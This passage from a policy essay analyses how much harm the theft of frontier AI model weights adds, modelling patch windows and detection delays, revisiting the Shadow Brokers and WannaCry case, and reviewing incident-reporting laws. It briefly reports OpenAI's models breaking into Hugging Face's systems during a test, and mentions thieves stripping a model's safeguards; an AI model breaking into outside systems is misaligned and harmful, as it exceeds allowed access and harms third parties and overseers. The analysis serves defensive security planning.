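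Nevo's reply shows that a stolen model stays dangerous, but not how much harm the theft adds. If attackers could download an equally capable open-weight model 60 days later, the theft gives them only 60 extra days of access. Those days can add more harm than their share of the window suggests, because of the work defenders would have finished in that time.

### Losing the last third of a window

In the earlier example of a 180-day window, defenders need 87 days to check a flaw, fix it and install the fix, so only flaws found in the first 93 days are fixed before the window closes. If someone steals the weights on day 120 and attackers can use them at once, the window is a third shorter, and only flaws found in the first 33 days are fixed in time. At ten flaws a day, that is 330 flaws instead of 930, a loss of about 65%.

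The loss is so large because the 87 days stay the same, and all the lost time comes out of the 93 useful days. If a theft shortens a window of W days by d days, and the steps after finding a flaw take L days, the share of finished work it removes is

d / (W − L)

and not d / W. The difference grows as the window gets shorter. In a 120-day window, losing the last 30 days would leave three useful days of searching out of 33, so a theft that removed a quarter of the window would cost 91% of the finished work.

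Defenders in the 180-day example still fix the other 600 flaws by day 180. Each flaw stays open for one to 60 days after the theft, about 30 on average, while attackers can search for it with the same model. The 65% figure therefore overstates the damage if attackers need weeks to find and exploit these flaws.

### Starting attacks while more systems are exposed

A second calculation concerns flaws whose fixes are already available but not yet installed everywhere. Suppose half the remaining exposed systems get the fix every 43 days, using Verizon's median as a rough guide. If attacks that need the stolen model start 60 days early, attackers find

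2^(60/43) = 2.63

times as many exposed systems. If the damage each day is proportional to the number of exposed systems, the total damage from then on is also about 2.6 times as large. All the extra damage happens in the additional 60 days.

This result depends heavily on how systems get patched. The table compares the 43-day rate with a faster one, based on the nine-day median for a single machine, and with a case like PHP2Shell, in which perhaps half the systems never get a patch. It starts with 100 exposed systems on day 120 and counts one unit of damage for each day a system is exposed to attack, until a year after day 180.

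| How fast systems get the fix | Damage if attacks start on day 120 | Damage if attacks start on day 180 | Ratio | Damage added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 9 days | 1,300 | 13 | 100 | 1,290 |
| Half every 43 days | 6,200 | 2,350 | 2.6 | 3,850 |
| Half never, the rest as in the row above | 24,350 | 19,430 | 1.25 | 4,920 |

The ratio is highest where the theft adds the least damage. With fast patching, almost nothing would have been left to attack on day 180, so even modest damage before then is large by comparison. The figure of 2.6 measures how much an early start matters relative to what would have happened anyway, but it is a poor guide to the size of the damage.

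### When a theft matters less

Defenders can limit their losses by searching the most important software first. Suppose the damage that a day's search prevents halves every 30 days as they move on to less important programs. The first 33 days then provide about 60% of the benefit of all 93, so the theft removes 40% of the benefit instead of 65%. Anthropic followed roughly this order in Project Glasswing.

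Attackers also gain less from a theft if an open-weight model is about to appear. The Mythos Preview window lasted about 146 days, so a theft on day 120, in early August, would have put attackers only 26 days ahead of GLM-5.3's release. That would have removed 18% of the window, but it would have cut the useful part of the search by 44%, from 59 days to 33. A theft in September would have added much less, because attackers could already download a model nearly as good. RAND notes that guarding individual copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer itself has published it.

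The thief must also be able to run and use the model. The largest models take up terabytes of storage and need many advanced chips, which rules out a person with one gaming computer but not a well-funded criminal group. Each of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus, so a thousand attempts at that price would cost about $85,000. A thief with few chips would have to make those attempts slowly.

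Skill is becoming less of an obstacle. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded in its misuse report that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That conclusion is sweeping, given that it rests on cases one company detected. The exploits produced by undergraduates support a more modest claim, that people without a professional team can now do some of this work.

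The number of people who get the stolen model may matter most. An open release gives a model to everyone, but a government that steals one may keep it for its own agencies. Suppose the government would carry out a twentieth of the attacks expected after an open release. In the 43-day example, starting those attacks 60 days early adds about 8% to the total damage, compared with 163% if every attacker gets the model 60 days early.

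A government that steals a model has good reasons not to share it. Banerjee points out that publishing a stolen American model would harm the government's diplomatic relations, and that the developer could prove the theft if it had trained the model to react to a secret passphrase. But a thief could sell copies to other states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could strip a model's safeguards and redistribute it widely, which would have much the same effect as an open release.

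A single user can also do great harm by carefully choosing targets such as power grids or military networks. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention away from the risks of closed models like its own.

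Finally, defenders may get a stronger model in time to help. A better bug-finder would do little in the first weeks after a theft, because it would still take 87 days to get from finding a bug to installing the fix. An AI monitor that recognises attacks could help sooner. If it stopped half of all attacks from day 120 on, total damage in the 43-day example would fall from 2.6 times to 1.3 times what it would have been with neither the theft nor the monitor. That would prevent most of the damage added by the theft, but only for organisations that had the monitor working on day 120, and hospitals and utilities would probably be among the last to install it.

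### Economic rivalry, hacking and biology

The depreciation argument works best for economic rivalry, because customers compare a model with the best alternative they can buy. Nevo thought a theft might still put a thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be, and *AI Security Priorities* says that rivals who steal weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. Those estimates look too high for China's leading developers, whose open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only months in 2026. They are more plausible for a country without a strong developer of its own.

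Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues, more alarmingly, that by stealing one file, the model's weights, a rival could match an investment of trillions of dollars and decades of work. But the rival would keep up only until the leader's next model, unless the thief also learned how to build one. The essay treats protecting the developer's research methods as more urgent, and considers the weights most important as companies approach artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

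Banerjee identifies an unreleased model that speeds up AI research as an important exception. If a rival used one to double its pace of research for six months, it would do a year's work in that time and keep the results after the stolen model became obsolete. Research also needs chips for experiments, so the rival might not double its pace. But if AI is already driving much of the progress at American companies, as Amodei writes, this kind of theft is becoming more valuable even as ordinary models age faster.

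For hacking, the argument is partly right, because a newer model can help defenders find the flaws that a stolen one would exploit. But against a factory that updates its controllers once a year, the stolen model will be nearly as useful at the end of a window as at the beginning.

The argument is weakest for biology, which Nevo named as one of his greatest concerns. People do not become less vulnerable to a virus when a company releases a better model, and a vaccine would still take months.

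The calculation for software flaws does not apply to every biological defence, however. If a government orders 500 million respirators for delivery at a steady rate over 18 months, it will have about 111 million after four months and 167 million after six. A theft that ends a six-month window two months early therefore cuts both the window and the number of respirators delivered in it by a third. But if the factory needs three months to start production, the same theft leaves the government with one month of deliveries instead of three.

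Theft also gives people more time to misuse the model, which adds to the expected harm even if no defence would have improved in that time. Suppose free access to a model creates a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak that kills a million people. Sixty extra days of access would add about 1,600 expected deaths. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a short delay can matter a lot when the possible harm is so large. The delay matters less against novices, who may need a year of laboratory practice before they can use the model's advice.

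### When better security is worth most

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reliably keep out the most capable states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which may stop criminals but not the best government hackers. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against such hackers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching the fifth level could take five years of research. For the next few windows, delaying a theft by weeks or months is a more realistic goal than preventing it.

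How much a delay helps depends on how far the defensive work has got. In the 180-day example, postponing a theft from day 30 to day 60 does not let defenders deal with any more flaws in time, because no fix is in place before day 87, but postponing it from day 120 to day 150 lets them deal with another 300. If attackers can break into most exposed systems within days, a delay helps most when defenders have nearly finished a large batch of fixes. If attacks do steady damage over many months, an early delay also prevents a lot of harm, because more systems are still exposed at that point.

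The timing of stronger security matters to the developer because isolating systems and restricting employees' access to sensitive information could, Mehta reports, slow the development of new models. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers a security measure that slows a company's work by 50% while Chinese rivals are close behind. Over a year, the company would lose six months of progress, about as much as the lead over open-weight models in hacking. Over the 60 days in which most fixes are reaching users, it would lose one month. A developer could therefore accept tighter restrictions for those weeks even if it could not sustain them permanently. It could also wait until the fixes are in place before copying the weights to new data centres.

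According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic has accepted a delay of this length. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. In the second example, half the remaining exposed systems get a fix every 43 days, or about six weeks, so owners could use the delay to patch flaws that current models have found. The delay would also keep a stolen copy of Mythos 5.2 closer to the frontier until the next model arrives, which would matter to a commercial rival but hardly to someone attacking a hospital.

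## Why is undetected theft worse than capability that spreads in the open?

A developer can respond to a theft only if it knows about it. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, anyone who followed the news could see that attackers now had a much better model. A bank could install its waiting patches that weekend, a hospital could disconnect its oldest machines, and security teams could watch their logs more closely. If a thief secretly copies a model's weights, attackers also gain a new ability, but defenders keep to their old schedule because they think they still have months to prepare.

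The thief can spend those months collecting flaws. In the earlier example, ten new flaws are found each day and each takes 87 days to deal with, so about 870 known flaws are open at any time after the first three months. A thief who searches the same software with the same model would probably find many of them. If defenders knew about the theft, they could rush out fixes for the most dangerous ones.

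### What a warning is worth

Suppose a fix is available, but 100 systems still don't have it on the day of the theft. If nobody detects the theft, owners patch at a routine pace. Half of the remaining systems get the fix every 43 days, which leaves 38 vulnerable after 60 days. If the theft is detected, owners can treat it as an emergency by working overtime, shortening their tests and disconnecting what they can't patch. If that halves the number of vulnerable systems every 14 days, only 5 are left after 60 days. The thief is equally capable in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from knowing about the theft.

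The 14 days are an assumption. The table also shows what happens if defenders learn of the theft halfway through. Its last column totals the days the 100 systems spend open.

| When defenders learn of the theft | Still open on day 60 | Total days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5% | 1,920 |
| On day 30 | 14% | 3,340 |
| Not within 60 days | 38% | 3,850 |

How much a late warning helps depends on how the thief attacks. If he saves everything for one large attack on day 60, a warning on day 30 provides 73% of the benefit of an immediate one, because defenders still have a month to close systems. If he attacks steadily from the first day, the same warning provides only 26%, because most of the exposure has happened by then.

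The example covers only flaws that already have a fix. For flaws without one, a warning helps mainly by giving owners a reason to isolate their systems.

### The stolen NSA tools

Since nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, the best evidence comes from stolen hacking tools. The NSA had programs for breaking into Windows, including EternalBlue, which attacked its network file sharing.

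Schneier on Security's *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools* (2017) puts the theft in 2012 or 2013, based on the dates in the files and the tools' limited support for Windows 8. The tools relied on eight flaws, three of which Microsoft had already fixed by then. Of the five that still worked, Microsoft fixed one in 2014, after someone noticed attackers using it. The other four stayed open for about four years after the theft, until the NSA told Microsoft about them in early 2017. That fits the slow rate of rediscovery that Ablon and Bogart measured, although five flaws are a tiny sample.

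The theft became visible when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to sell the tools in January 2017 and posted screenshots of their codenames, as Computerworld reported. Microsoft received a tip around the same time, according to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017). In February it postponed all its security updates without explanation. On 14 March it fixed the flaws behind EternalBlue and three related tools but did not credit anyone with finding them, as Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) points out.

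The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process*, from emptywheel, calculates that the NSA had at least 96 days' notice by then. On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to launch WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, locked files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 300,000 computers, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*.

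The warning gave Windows users 59 days to install a fix before WannaCry. Microsoft took about two months to release the patch after the warning. If it had first heard of the flaws on 14 April, when the tools became public, and taken equally long, the patch would have come out in mid-June, a month after the attack. Microsoft would surely have hurried, but users would have had much less time to install the fix, and perhaps none.

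Many of them did not use the 59 days. If half the remaining machines had received the patch every 43 days, 39% would still have been unpatched on 12 May, compared with 5% at the emergency pace. Those rates come from the example and don't measure what happened in 2017. But the security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it saw ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. For the older Windows XP, Microsoft had built a fix in February but released it to everyone only after WannaCry.

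Owners were slow to install the patch partly because the warning had not reached them. Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, cites a Washington Post report that NSA officials failed to tell the outside world how serious the flaw was. Fortune (2017) reports that the Department of Homeland Security did urge companies to install the patch, and quotes experts who put more blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who hadn't patched than on the NSA. That judgement is too generous to the NSA for the first month, when most users had no way to know that this patch mattered more than others. It is fairer for the four weeks after 14 April, when the attack code was public, though warnings were little help to organisations that couldn't install the patch.

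The NSA could also have warned Microsoft much earlier. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) reports that some NSA staff had worried about EternalBlue's power long before the leak. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only when it could no longer keep the tool from becoming public. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to stay silent after a suspected theft, because admitting it could drive away customers and damage the company's reputation.

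### How long intruders stay hidden

The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, down from 146 days in 2015. But Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage, which more closely resembles how a government would steal a model. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network equipment with little monitoring, stayed for nearly 400 days.

If a spy had copied Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and stayed hidden for 122 days, Mandiant's median, Anthropic would have found out on 7 August. Defenders would then have had 24 days left before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The time between theft and discovery could be shorter, because a spy may need months inside a network to reach the weights, and AI companies may watch their systems more closely than most of Mandiant's clients do. It could also be longer, because the median leaves out intrusions that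 nobody has discovered.

Victims often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In 2025, they detected it themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases and heard about it from an outsider in another 34%, Kovacs (2026) reported in SecurityWeek. Most of the rest presumably heard from the attackers, for example through a ransom note. Someone stealing a model in secret would not send one.

In Rodriguez and Harris' interview, Nevo describes the SolarWinds break-in, which began in 2019 and shows how much a patient intruder can reach. A group working for Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in updates from SolarWinds, a company whose software many large organisations used. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, including several US government departments. The group had undetected access for roughly 14 months.

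### Why a hidden thief may do less damage

The Russian group used its back door against only a little over 200 of the 18,000 organisations, about 1%, and a person directed each of those attacks. If the group had used it everywhere, it would have been discovered much sooner. Similarly, attackers lost the use of the flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2014 because they had exploited it where someone could notice.

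Symantec, another security company, found in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group, which may have captured the tools during an NSA attack, used them against only a few targets. Within a month of publication, criminals used EternalBlue against hundreds of thousands of machines. The open release did more visible damage than the earlier secret use, although nobody knows what the spies took.

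In the 60-day example, a secret theft would do more damage than an open release only if the thief could carry out a large enough share of the attacks. Suppose damage is proportional to both the number of attackers and the number of unpatched systems. After an open release, everyone attacks but owners patch at the emergency pace, whereas after a secret theft only one state attacks while owners patch at the routine pace. If attacks are steady, the state does more damage only if it accounts for at least half of the attacks that would follow an open release. If it saves its flaws for a single attack on day 60, about 13% is enough, because so many more systems are still unpatched. The share assumed earlier for a government thief is one-twentieth, so the open release does more damage in both cases.

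So an undetected theft by one cautious spy agency is usually less harmful than publication. But for any given thief, the theft is nearly always worse if nobody detects it. The thief may also sell the model or lose it to someone else, as the NSA lost its tools, and defenders would then have had no time to prepare.

Thieves may also need less caution when using a stolen AI model than a stolen tool. Investigators who know EternalBlue can recognise it wherever they find it, but a model can write a new exploit for each target. A victim who discovers one exploit therefore learns little about the others or where they came from.

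A warning can do harm too. Emergency updates can break systems, and staff who have worked through two false alarms may ignore the third. Suppose an emergency response costs $1 billion in overtime and outages, and prevents $10 billion of damage if the theft is real. It is worthwhile only if the chance of a theft is above 10%. Cheaper steps, such as searching logs for intruders, make sense on weaker evidence. A thief who sees the alarm may also attack or publish at once, before the flaws he knows about are fixed. The Shadow Brokers published their stolen exploits a month after Microsoft's patch, though nobody outside the group knows whether the patch prompted them.

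### Planning for a theft nobody has noticed

When a developer finds an intruder, it should plan from the earliest date on which the intruder could have stolen the weights. Suppose it finds one on 1 September and its logs go back 90 days, to 3 June. If the earliest entries already show the intruder, he could have arrived in April. The developer should assume that he took the model as soon as it existed and he could reach it, unless other evidence rules that out. For this reason, Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer than 90 days.

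The date also matters to owners of other systems. A patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so anyone who had an exposed system after the earliest plausible date should also look for signs of a break-in.

Developers can make a theft easier to notice by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model takes 23 days to copy, which gives staff time to spot the transfer. A speed limit doesn't stop an employee who can carry out a disk. Since outsiders discover about a third of break-ins, a developer also needs a contact whom cloud companies, rivals and intelligence agencies can reach at any hour.

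The lists of unfixed flaws need the same protection as the weights. Nevo points out that capable attackers can get a steady supply of new flaws by breaking into the channels people use to report them. Anthropic's open-source search alone had about 4,500 reported flaws without a known fix in November. A thief with the details of those flaws could attack a lot of software without stealing a model.

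A developer should also agree in advance whom it will tell, because it will have little time to negotiate after a theft. Software makers need to know which fixes to release early. Hospitals and utilities need to know what to install or disconnect, and how urgently, but they don't need to know about the theft. A general instruction to install all waiting updates also reveals less than a hint about one program. A hint about PHP was enough for Chainguard to find the flaw overnight.

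The chance of an unnoticed theft is another reason to fix the worst flaws first. Flaws that let an attack spread by itself, as WannaCry did, are among the worst because one neglected computer can endanger every other unpatched machine on its network.

### Who has to be told?

American law does little to ensure that anyone gets a warning. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", as a California State Assembly analysis puts it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that California then gives the developer 15 days to report the theft. New York gives 72 hours. Developers therefore have to report a theft only after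 the stolen model has hurt someone, when the best time for a warning has passed.

California also has a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone apparently doesn't trigger it. The state publishes only anonymised yearly totals, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. An earlier version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have covered the theft itself if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm.

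In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report even this attack. They want theft to be reportable whether or not it has caused harm.

European rules are stricter. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, finds that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights.

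Two bills in the US Congress would require developers to report theft even if it has not caused an injury. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers seven days to report a theft, or an attempt with a credible chance of success, to the Commerce Department. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe a theft has happened. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Neither bill is law, and Congress has also not passed the two newer proposals that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes.

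Switching to the emergency pace three days after the theft rather than seven makes a fairly small difference. In the 60-day example, 5.7% of systems are still open at the end if defenders switch after three days, compared with 6.5% if they switch after seven. Taking four months to discover the theft does far more harm, and so does failing to tell the people who have to install the fixes.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary four-point agreement with President Trump that focuses on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and also includes board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Good auditors might find a theft sooner, or notice that a company keeps its logs for only 90 days. But someone still has to warn the owners of vulnerable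 systems, and the agreement is mainly about other matters.

Both bills send the developer's report to the Commerce Department. The AI Incident Reporting Act lets the department share it with other agencies and requires it to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Act sets no such deadline for telling a software maker or a hospital. Arnold and Llerena want the government to have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies. For theft, it would be better to require the government to do so, with a deadline as short as the one for Congress.
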